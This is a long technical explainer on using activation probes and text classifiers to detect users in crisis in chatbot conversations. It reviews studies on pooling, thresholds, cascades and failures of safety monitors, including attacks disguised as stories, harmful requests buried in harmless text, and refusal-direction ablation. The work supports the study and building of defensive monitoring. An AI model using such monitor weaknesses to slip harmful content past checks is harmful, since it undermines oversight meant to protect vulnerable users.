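A score of 0.73 can correspond to a much lower than 73% chance of a crisis, because developers often train on equal numbers of crisis and harmless messages. Suppose 73% of the messages with this score in such a balanced set were crisis messages. If crisis messages made up 0.05% of messages in actual use, in line with OpenAI's estimate, about 1 in 740 messages with the same score would be a crisis message.

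A probe often has more weights than training examples. With 3,072 weights and 300 examples, it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its score on the training examples is not evidence that it works. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights to discourage memorising, and they score the probe only on examples it has not seen. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. As a further check, they can shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should then do no better than chance on new examples.

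Training a probe on a few examples from the service where it will be used can improve it a great deal. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic messages, then on examples from the datasets they wanted it to handle. As few as 32 of these examples improved it noticeably.

### From token scores to one score

The formula gives a score for every token, and a long chat has thousands of tokens. The developer has to combine these scores into one score for the conversation, a step called pooling. Here, *s*ⱼ is the score of token *j* before the squeezing function σ is applied, and *n* is the number of tokens.

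The table below applies six ways of pooling to two invented chats of 2,000 tokens each. The first chat has one alarming sentence of 20 tokens near the start, and each of those tokens scores 4. The second chat is harmless, but the word "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen program scores 3.5. Every other token in both chats scores −3. The last two columns show the final score after applying σ.

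| Pooling | Formula | Alarming sentence | One stray word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | *s*ₙ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) ÷ *n* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | largest *s*ⱼ | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Moving average | largest *e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ = 0.5*s*ⱼ + 0.5*e*ⱼ₋₁ | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Rolling mean | largest (*s*ⱼ₋₉ + … + *s*ⱼ) ÷ 10 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Attention | Σ exp(*q* · *a*ⱼ)(*v* · *a*ⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(*q* · *a*ⱼ) | 0.34 | 0.06 |

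Averaging the scores over the whole chat dilutes the alarming sentence with 1,980 harmless tokens. Taking the maximum detects the sentence but scores the stray word just as high. A rolling mean over ten tokens separates the two chats because it is high only when several neighbouring tokens score high.

Attention pooling learns two lists of weights. The list *v* scores each token, as *w* does in the simple probe, and *q* sets how much that token counts. The table assumes that each high-scoring token counts 50 times as much as an ordinary one. That would be enough for the alarming sentence to bring the score to 0.95 in a chat of 200 tokens, but in a chat of 2,000 the harmless tokens outweigh it.

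The last-token row may be too pessimistic, because the last token's activations can carry information about an earlier sentence. Whether they still do 1,900 tokens later depends on the model and the conversation.

Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern with real probes. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones that contained a request for help with an attack among repositories of code. Mean pooling missed 99% of these requests and attention missed 88%. A probe that used maximum pooling in both training and testing missed 0.4% but flagged 8% of long harmless prompts. The moving average missed 2% and flagged 14%. The design they selected for further work applies attention within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest window score. It missed 3% and flagged 1%. Crisis chats are rarely as long as these prompts, so the dilution should be milder.

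The ranking was different in the high-stakes study, which used much shorter texts. Attention, the mean and an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens did best, and the last token did worst. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging what is at stake often depends on the whole text, which is also true of some crises. In the earlier landlord example, the empty flat, the rehomed dog and "after Sunday" are each harmless alone, so a window of ten tokens may never score high. An operator worried about both kinds of conversation could run two probes, since each adds little computation.

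Attention can also give too much weight to the wrong words. In one prompt about a signal jammer, *v* gave the word "jammer" a high score, but *q* gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes. A crisis probe could make a similar mistake if a user in danger says a question is for a novel.

### Choosing a layer

A probe can read a property more easily from some layers than from others, so developers usually train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B this way. The Gemini probes read a layer near the middle of the model.

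In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) of Cardiff University trained linear probes to detect self-harm posts at every layer of four small open models. They used two public datasets. The first was X-Sensitive, a collection of posts from X, from which they took 200 posts labelled as self-harm and 200 with none of the dataset's six sensitive labels, which also include drugs, sex and profanity. The second was SH-Detection, from which they took 600 social media posts, half of them about self-harm. They trained each probe on the activations of the post's last token and measured AUROC by five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the result at each model's best layer.

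| Model | Parameters | Layers | X-Sensitive | SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 28 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 28 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 34 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The best layer was always the last or second to last. Scores depended more on the dataset than on the model, although the smallest model was clearly weaker on X-Sensitive. The other three models are too close to rank on that dataset, because their scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between folds. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap between the datasets to X-Sensitive's figurative language and SH-Detection's cleaner labels.

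They also read through the probes' mistakes on X-Sensitive. The probes mostly missed self-harm posts that used metaphor, referred to pop culture, or discussed a legal case or the news. The false alarms were mainly mental health campaigning, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Text classifiers make much the same mistakes. Some of the misses may be harmless in practice, since a person can post about a court case involving self-harm without being in danger.

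The study also compared the directions that separate self-harm posts from harmless ones at different layers. The researchers computed each direction by subtracting the average activations of harmless posts from those of self-harm posts. Directions in neighbouring layers were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.76 to 0.92, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity between the first and last thirds of a model was only 0.14 to 0.38. A developer who switches to a different layer therefore has to train a new probe.

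Some developers skip training and use this difference between averages as the detector. That would probably work less well on Gemma. Its trained probes were among the best, but its two groups were the least separated along this single direction, apparently because the signal is spread thinly over many of the numbers. A trained probe can combine many weak signals that the difference between averages doesn't isolate.

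These results show that small models represent self-harm in a form a simple probe can often read, but they are weak evidence of how well a detector would work in practice. The test used single posts rather than conversations, and half of the posts were about self-harm. Each reported score is also slightly too high, because it comes from the best of 16 to 34 layers, chosen on the same folds that produced the score. The study didn't run a text classifier on the same posts, so it can't show whether activations provide any information beyond the text itself.

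The late layers may not be best in other models either. If a probe reads only the last token, information from the whole post must have reached that token by the layer the probe reads, which could favour late layers. McKenzie and colleagues' probes read every token and worked well from a layer before the middle, although their model was also much larger and the property they detected was different.

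### Setting a threshold and running live

The developer then picks a threshold using examples held out from training. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted total of errors, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. An operator looking for suicide risk would probably give misses more weight. After fixing the threshold, the developer needs another set of examples, preferably from a different source, to measure how well it works. Google's test used prompts unlike those in the training and validation sets, because live traffic also differs from the data a developer collects.

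In live use, the software copies the activations at the chosen layer as the model reads each token. It multiplies them by the stored weights, updates the pooled score and compares it with the threshold. A rolling mean needs only the last ten scores. Attention pooling needs only two running totals, the numerator and denominator of its weighted average, so a long chat does not slow it down. In Llama 3.2 3B, a linear probe adds about 3,000 multiplications per token to the model's own roughly 3 billion.

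The operator needs access to the model's activations to run a probe. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has this access, but one that uses a model through a commercial API usually receives only text, so it would depend on the model's owner to run the probe.

### When the probe learns words instead of risk

Training rewards any pattern that separates the two groups of examples, often including individual words. Suppose that one number in the activations is 1 when the text mentions dying and another is 1 when the writer is at risk. The two nearly always occur together in the training examples, so training gives each a weight of 2 and sets *b* to −3. A message that mentions dying and comes from a writer at risk then scores 0.73. "I'm dying of embarrassment" scores 0.27, and so does a veiled disclosure from a writer at risk who never mentions dying. The probe would look accurate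 until it was used on messages like these, where only one of the two is present.

McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe made this mistake even though they had tried to filter out give-away words. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, but not the same message with "emergency" deleted. Mild phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious. That would be dangerous in a medical emergency, since people often play down their symptoms.

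One way to check for this is to train a word-count classifier on the same task. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) did so in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, a study of how the wording of a worry changes a chatbot's reply. They wrote 653 mild concerns in six versions each, without explicit crisis language. One basic version began "I've been feeling emotionally unsettled lately", while the clinical-record version began "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty". They gave the prompts to seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and sorted the replies by whether they offered restrained support or read more into the message than it said.

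The wording had a large effect. According to the paper's appendix, Gemma-9B inferred more than the message stated in 35% of replies for the basic version and 96% for the clinical record, although the main text gives 63% for the clinical record.

The probes tried to predict the type of reply from the activations, so the study tests how well a probe reads the model's behaviour, not the user's risk. Bedoui and colleagues trained each probe on five of the wordings and tested it on the sixth. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two types of reply, was 0.73 to 0.83. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 to 0.52. A TF-IDF classifier that counted words and word pairs in the prompt scored 0.89 to 0.94.

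The probes therefore detected a real pattern, but word counts predicted the reply better. The comparison is not quite fair to the probes, because the TF-IDF classifier appears to have been trained on all six wordings, while the probes were tested on one absent from their training data. But the probes used activations from the end of the reply, so they had information about the reply itself that the word counts lacked. In the paper, no single layer was best across models.

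A developer can test a crisis probe in the same way, by holding out a whole style of message from training and swapping or deleting suspicious words. Test messages without the usual vocabulary are also useful, since people often express suicidal thoughts through metaphor, abstraction or emotional flatness. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) provides more than 1,200 synthetic cases in which the suicidal thoughts are implicit.

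### A readable signal may not be one the model uses

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about risk, but not that this information affects what the chatbot writes. For instance, a model may represent a writer's likely age even when its answer to a particular question doesn't depend on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how models work internally, lists this as a general limit of probes, which detect correlations rather than causes.

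A probe can work well by reading activations that only correlate with a user being in crisis, even if the chatbot doesn't use them when it replies. A high probe score therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot recognised the danger and ignored it, and changing those activations may not improve the replies.

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labelled crisis messages. It is a second network that learns to break activations down into separate features, which a person then tries to interpret. *pSAE-chiatry* used this method on the small model Gemma-2-2B and found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none for mania or paranoia. The model may not represent those states, or the method may have missed them. Finding a suicide feature does not by itself show that the model's replies depend on it.

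To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers can remove it and see what changes. If *d* is a direction of length 1 in the activations, they replace each list *a* with:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *d*)*d*

Removing the direction *d* sets the activations' component along *d* to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With *a* = (0.8, −0.2, 1.1) and *d* = (0, 0, 1), the result is (0.8, −0.2, 0). As a control, the researchers remove a random direction, because any damage to the activations might change the output.

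Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, used this method to study why chatbots sometimes refuse to talk to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They found a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, using no examples about suicide or self-harm. A suicidal post's position along this direction predicted whether the model would refuse to engage, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 8B.

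Removing the direction showed that the models were using it. The test used sets of posts from r/SuicideWatch, half of which the model had originally refused. Llama's refusal rate, including replies that only referred the user elsewhere, fell from 34% to 0.3%. Phi's fell from 35% to 19%, and its explicit refusals almost disappeared. Removing a random direction left both models refusing about 31% of the posts.

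But the replies got worse. An LLM judge checked each one for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The share with at least one fault rose from 45% to 71% for Phi and from 48% to 72% for Llama. Both models also mentioned suicide or self-harm less often.

The direction in this experiment controls refusal, so the result does not show whether the models use a signal for suicide risk. To test that, researchers would have to remove the crisis probe's own direction, *w*, and check whether the chatbot still responds to the danger. Removing a direction for ordinary sadness would be a useful control, as would removing a random one. The experiment does suggest a risk in training a crisis probe. If most of the crisis examples are messages that the chatbot would refuse, the probe may learn to predict refusal and miss users in crisis whose messages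 the chatbot would answer.

A model may respond badly even when it has been told about the risk. When Goel and colleagues added labels describing the suicidal themes in the r/SuicideWatch posts, faulty replies became significantly more common in four of eight models and did not become significantly less common in any. Without the labels, a response protocol written with clinicians reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

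## Comparing probes and text classifiers on the same data

No published study appears to have compared probes and text classifiers on the same real crisis conversations. The most detailed comparisons cover two related tasks: detecting conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In both, the best probes performed nearly as well as language models that read the text, while using a tiny fraction of the computation. But on the one test set about mental health, the probes did worse than almost every text detector.

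### What a fair comparison requires

Both detectors should use the same conversations up to the same point. If the probe uses activations from the end of the chatbot's reply while the classifier receives only the user's message, the probe has more information. The labels should not come from a model that is also being tested, because an LLM judge built on GPT-4o would have an advantage on labels written by GPT-4o.

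The test conversations should come from a different source than the training conversations, since any dataset can contain accidental clues to its labels. Llorente-Saguer (2026) found such a clue in two widely used sets of prompts, as reported in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. Every harmful prompt ended with a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a rule that checked only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, warns that even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 may not have identified malicious content.

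A fair comparison also requires tuning both detectors to a similar degree. Tillman and Mossing found in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes beat the best prompted model only after training on examples from the target datasets. They attribute the difference in results partly to having optimised their prompts more heavily, and partly to Tillman and Mossing's use of real training data that was closer to the test data.

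AUROC alone isn't enough to compare probes with text classifiers, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of crises at the threshold an operator would use. Suppose one detector scores 5% of harmless messages, all of them jokes about dying, above every crisis, and scores the rest below every crisis. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages, it flags only jokes and misses every crisis. A second detector scores 95% of crises above every harmless message and the other 5% below all of them. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but it catches 95% of crises at the same false positive rate.

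Llorente-Saguer's results show the same effect on real detectors, which had to separate harmful instructions, such as requests for help with a crime, from harmless ones. The probes read activations from 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The figures for the first two probes in the table are averages over the 12 models.

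| Detector | Input | AUROC | Sensitivity at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, optimised weights | Activations | 0.982 | 80% |
| Probe, difference between averages | Activations | 0.975 | 71% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.959 | 58% |
| WildGuard 7B | Text | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 0.994 | 93% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Text | 0.939 | 30% |

The two probes differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in sensitivity. ShieldGemma missed 70% of the harmful prompts at this threshold, despite its fairly high AUROC of 0.939.

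Two of the text classifiers clearly beat the probes, but they are far larger than the models the probes read. The probes improved when Llorente-Saguer put the prompts in each model's chat format and read the last token. On the four models tested this way, average sensitivity rose to 91%, close to Llama Guard's. Small differences between detectors mean little because the test contained 750 harmless prompts, so each figure at 1% false positives depends on the seven or eight harmless prompts that the detector scored highest.

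### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues ran a broader comparison on detecting "high-stakes" conversations, such as those about medical treatment or investments. They trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B, using roughly 8,000 synthetic messages.

The text detectors were Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned some of the models with up to 12 billion parameters on the same synthetic messages and prompted others without further training. For each prompted model, they tried four prompts and picked one using development examples. They computed a score by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to a "high-stakes" and a "low-stakes" answer, which avoided refusals and let them adjust the threshold.

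They tested everything on six outside datasets, each balanced so that half the examples were high-stakes.

| Test set | Contents | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations involving harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts written to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports by doctors | 604 |
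| Mental Health | Social media statements, many about mental health | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

GPT-4o labelled both the training messages and the test sets. The researchers checked 20 examples from each test set and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them and with each other on 78%. Still, the probes and fine-tuned models probably had a small advantage over the prompted models, because only they could learn GPT-4o's particular way of labelling high stakes during training.

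The attention probe's mean AUROC across the six sets was 0.916, which was higher than the score of every 1-billion-parameter model and about the same as the scores of models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best text detector was Llama 3.3 70B itself, prompted to judge the conversation. The paper gives its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the probe's.

The gap was wider at a low false positive rate. At 1% false positives, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text detector caught 55%. Both missed so many that McKenzie and colleagues advise against using probes, or most of the text detectors, on their own where false alarms directly affect users. The probes caught substantially more at false positive rates of 20 to 40%, but those rates would be tolerable only if a second detector checked the flagged cases.

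The probes had learned more than vocabulary, since a classifier based on word counts did far worse on the test sets. Individual words could still cause errors, as in the "emergency exit doors" message described earlier. Humour sometimes lowered the score of a serious message, as did surrounding a harmful request with harmless text. For example, one prompt asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people. Both weaknesses would matter in crisis detection, because people joke about suicidal thoughts and mention them in the middle of ordinary requests.

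The text detectors in this study are now old, and a current language model would probably classify these conversations better. Probes might also do better with activations from a newer chatbot. Using a larger model gave a modest gain in this study, with probes reaching a mean AUROC of 0.887 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.916 on the 70B model.

#### Medical and mental health text

On the two medical sets, the probes performed about as well as the text detectors. Their sensitivity at 1% false positives was low on all six sets except MT Samples. But doctors wrote the MT Samples reports in professional language, and a chatbot user describing chest pain would write very differently. MTS Dialog contains patients' own words, but only 43 of its test examples are low-stakes. A single false alarm would give a false positive rate of 2.3%, so the set is too small to measure sensitivity at 1%. "High-stakes" is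 also much broader than "emergency". Advice about a planned heart operation is high-stakes even if the patient is in no immediate danger.

The probes did badly on the Mental Health set, which is the closest to suicide risk. The attention probe did worse than every text detector. A probe that averages token scores, giving high scores more weight, beat only the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. The probes' scores were also a poor match for the actual share of high-stakes posts, which the researchers take as a sign that the probes had not reliably learned what counted as high-stakes in this dataset.

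Some of the false alarms came from very short statements such as "What's the schedule?". Others came from long posts about depression that also discussed coping or sounded polite and hopeful. One such post said that depression "makes me want to kill myself", then described a way of venting and thanked people for reading. GPT-4o had labelled it low-stakes, so the probe's flag counted as an error, though a clinician looking for suicidal ideation could reasonably have flagged it too. The result is a reason for caution about using a general high-stakes probe on mental health text, but it is a poor estimate of how well a probe trained on clinicians' crisis labels would perform.

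#### Adding local examples

In a LessWrong summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 when the examples came from the kind of text they would handle. With 256 such examples, it rose above 0.97, higher than any of the text detectors.

This is encouraging for an operator with a small labelled sample, but it doesn't show that local examples would fix the problem with mental health text. The researchers left the Mental Health set out of this experiment because they had no development examples for it. They also didn't give the fine-tuned text models the same extra examples, which might have improved those models as much.

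Half of the added examples were high-stakes, a proportion that would be hard to match with crisis messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, an operator would have to search about 32,000 randomly chosen messages to find 16 with such signs. Searching only messages that an existing detector has flagged would be quicker, but it would leave out the kinds of crisis the detector misses.

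### Running cost

The case for probes is largely that they need less computation. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters and 140 billion for one with 70 billion. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, because it multiplies a list of 8,192 activations by two lists of weights. The smaller model therefore needs about a million times as many operations as the probe, and the larger one more than 8 million times as many.

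These ratios exclude the compute used to produce the activations, because the chatbot has already produced them. They may also overstate the compute an LLM judge needs. If the chatbot's own model acted as judge, the operator could add a question at the end of the conversation and reuse most of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues mention this option but did not test how it would affect accuracy.

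Probes can be made much larger and still need little compute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes with 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the model they read, Llama 3.1 8B. They reached an F1 of 99% on one set of harmful content and 83% and 84% on two others. Running many probes at once takes more compute, for example when an operator has separate probes for suicide, self-injury and several kinds of medical emergency. *GateWatch* (2026) replaces the probes' long lists of weights with small logical circuits and tests 1,000 of these detectors running beside one model. An operator with five or ten crisis probes would have little need for these circuits.

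Maintaining a probe may take more resources than running it. A text classifier can keep working when the operator updates the chatbot, but a probe may fail. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on the base versions of four models and applied them to the versions tuned to follow instructions. For three models, sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate was at most seven percentage points lower than that of a probe trained on the tuned version. For Gemma 3, sensitivity was 18%, compared with 75% for a probe trained on the tuned version. The AUROC was still 0.92, so an operator who checked only that figure could miss the failure. Operators therefore need to retest the probe after each model update, and often retrain it.

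### Requests for help with cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompted Gemini models that read the same text. The table shows results for the window-based attention probe they selected for further work and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate prompted model.

| Test | Probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
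| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations with several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Share of attacks missed** | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

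The researchers' weighted error total, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts, was 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash. The probe raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions that resembled attacks, while Flash missed about half as many attacks that developed over several turns or were embedded in a story.

If crisis detectors behaved the same way, a probe would raise fewer false alarms than a text classifier on harmless messages that resemble a crisis, but would more often miss danger that builds up gradually. The tested probe's weakness on gradual attacks may have come from its training data, though, since only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks spread over several turns.

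The researchers had trained the ordinary attention probe only on short prompts, and it missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. When they also trained it on long prompts, it missed 1.3%, so the activations did contain the information it needed. The window-based design did almost as well without the compute-heavy training on long prompts. Text detectors could also fail on long prompts; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of the attacks.

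The researchers did not tune the probes and prompted models quite equally. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. For the prompted models, they used a prompt from colleagues. They tried eight other prompts, but none improved the results significantly, so better prompting might not have changed much.

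### Combining a probe with a language model

Because a probe and a language model make different mistakes, an operator can use both in a cascade. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. The system treats a conversation as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it immediately if the score is above the upper one. The language model classifies the conversations that score in between.

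Suppose a crisis detector reads 100,000 messages, 50 of which show a crisis. The thresholds are 0.2 and 0.95. The LLM judge catches 90% of the crises it reads and flags 2% of the harmless messages.

| Probe score | Messages | Real crises | Decision | Crises flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 94,980 | 4 | No flag | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.95 | 5,000 | 30 | LLM judge decides | 27 | 99 |
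| Above 0.95 | 20 | 16 | Flag | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 100,000 | 50 | | 43 | 103 |

If the judge read every message, it would catch 45 crises and raise about 2,000 false alarms. The cascade catches two fewer crises, raises about 100 false alarms and calls the judge for only 5% of messages. A real cascade would probably do somewhat worse, because the messages it sends to the judge are the hard ones, and the judge would make more mistakes on them.

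The lower threshold matters most for safety because the four crises below it never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge could not raise the cascade's sensitivity above 92%. Removing the upper threshold would add only 20 calls to the judge here, although keeping it would allow an immediate response to the clearest cases.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by assuming that the language model classifies every conversation. They then gradually assign conversations to the probe from both ends of its score range, treating the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per call saved. Decisions at one end don't affect the other, so a computer can quickly find the best pair of thresholds for any budget.

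In these tests, a cascade that called Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of cases made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Calling Flash more often made the results worse. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at every budget.

These differences are uncertain because the error bars for most settings overlap. The researchers also chose the best settings using the test results, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is. The large saving in compute is much better established than the small gain in accuracy.

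McKenzie and colleagues tested a cascade that sent the conversations closest to the probe's median score to a language model, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending 40% of conversations gave the same AUROC as sending all of them. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma model to the probe improved the results, even though Gemma alone did worse than the probe. Adding a prompted model of the same size made the results much worse. No combination beat the prompted Llama 3.3 70B alone.

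The median rule is unsuitable for a live system, and McKenzie and colleagues advise against using their selection rule there. It worked in these tests because half of the examples were high-stakes, which put the uncertain cases near the middle. In ordinary traffic almost every conversation is harmless, so the median one might be about homework or a recipe, and the crises would score far above it.

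A cascade can also start with text analysis instead of a probe. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses only the text of posts, and has a language model extract details such as whether the writer mentions a plan, method or timing. A text-only cascade is the practical choice for an operator without access to the chatbot's activations.

### Evidence from crisis and mental health text

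Studies of actual crisis text have usually covered either probes or text classifiers, but not both. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested only probes, and Goel and colleagues used activations to predict refusals rather than risk. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) is closer to the question because it tries to detect suicide risk by reading more than a model's final token, but it is not known to include a test on chatbot conversations.

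Even comparisons among text detectors are rare. According to *Beyond the Flag*, few studies have compared moderation services with prompted language models on grading suicide risk. It describes a large related study by Kalinich and colleagues (2026), which tested 127 open models on tasks that included detecting suicidal ideation in synthetic text. Newer, larger and better instruction-tuned models did best, while versions specially trained on mental health or safety data did not reliably improve results. A fair test of a crisis probe should therefore compare it with a recent general-purpose model as well as a specialist classifier.

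*Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) comes closer to real chatbot use. It trained linear probes to estimate a user's distress from the conversation so far. Half of the training data came from emotional-support dialogues written by crowd workers and half from real conversations with ChatGPT. A language model labelled the user's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. The top category could include both someone upset about an exam and someone planning suicide, so a probe that estimates distress accurately could still be poor at identifying users in crisis.

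*Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews* (2025) compares methods for detecting post-traumatic stress disorder, rather than crisis, in real clinical conversations. Classifiers trained on embeddings from an unmodified language model did as well as or better than fully fine-tuned models, which supports the idea that a language model's internal representations can contain clinically useful information without special training. But the embeddings came from a separate model that read transcripts, so the method is an external classifier rather than a probe on a chatbot.

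Based on these studies, a probe is a reasonable candidate for the first stage of a cascade. The studies can't show how many crises it would miss, or whether it would beat a text classifier trained on the same conversations. The closest evidence on the comparison with text classifiers is McKenzie and colleagues' Mental Health result, which favours the text detectors but comes from 540 social media statements that GPT-4o labelled for stakes.

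An operator with clinician-labelled conversations could run the missing comparison. It would replay the conversations through the chatbot's current model to collect activations, train a probe and a text classifier on the same examples, and test both on conversations from a later period. The test would need enough crises, as well as many harmless conversations to estimate the false positive rate reliably. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 harmless conversations would produce only about ten false alarms.

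## Testing on long conversations and unstated risk

Most published tests give a detector a single message or post, so they leave out conversations in which the danger builds over many messages or several chats. They also seldom include users who are suicidal but never say so. A detector can fail on these cases because it doesn't have the earlier messages or because it misreads them.

### One question, two histories

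Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "How high is the old railway bridge?" People ask this for walks, photographs and school projects, so a detector that flagged it would raise almost nothing but false alarms. But this user has already sent three other messages, and each one changes the odds of a crisis:

odds after a message = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a message is among users in danger than among other users. The ratios below are invented, and the starting odds are 1 to 2,000.

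| Message | Likelihood ratio | Chance of crisis from this message alone | Chance after all messages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They let me go today, after twelve years" | 4 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| "My wife would be better off with the insurance" | 20 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| "Help me list the passwords for the bills so she can find them" | 10 | 0.5% | 29% |
| "How high is the old railway bridge?" | 15 | 0.7% | 86% |

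A detector that scores each message separately and keeps the highest score never estimates the risk at more than 1%. A detector that combines the messages reaches 86%, although that figure is too high because the cues are related. For example, someone who has just lost a job has ordinary reasons to sort out the bills. If the earlier messages had been about an engineering course, the bridge question would barely have changed the odds.

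*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) describes a similar question in an earlier vignette by McBain and colleagues, in which a user who has lost a job asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. Both cues are in one message, so the vignette tests whether a model connects them but not whether it would still do so 40 messages later. According to the same paper, earlier evaluations had not isolated the effect of spreading the same cues across an otherwise identical conversation.

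Labels for such a test have to take the conversation history into account. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), clinicians judged each turn of a simulated therapy conversation in light of everything before it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) gave its LLM judge a description of the scenario instead of the history, so that earlier replies would not influence its rating of the current one. That is reasonable for grading replies, but a live detector has no scenario description, and without the history its only input would be a question about a bridge.

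Cutting the text short can cause the same problem. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) labelled conversations from their titles and at most 2,400 characters (roughly 400 words) of the user's text. That may be enough to identify a topic, but it could easily leave out the message that changes the meaning of the others.

### Finding a disclosure deep in a conversation

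The largest study of conversation length, *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models still detect suicidal ideation after long stretches of other conversation. The researchers inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, after 0 to 200 speaker turns in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then assessed whether suicidal ideation was present.

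In every model family, F1 fell as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

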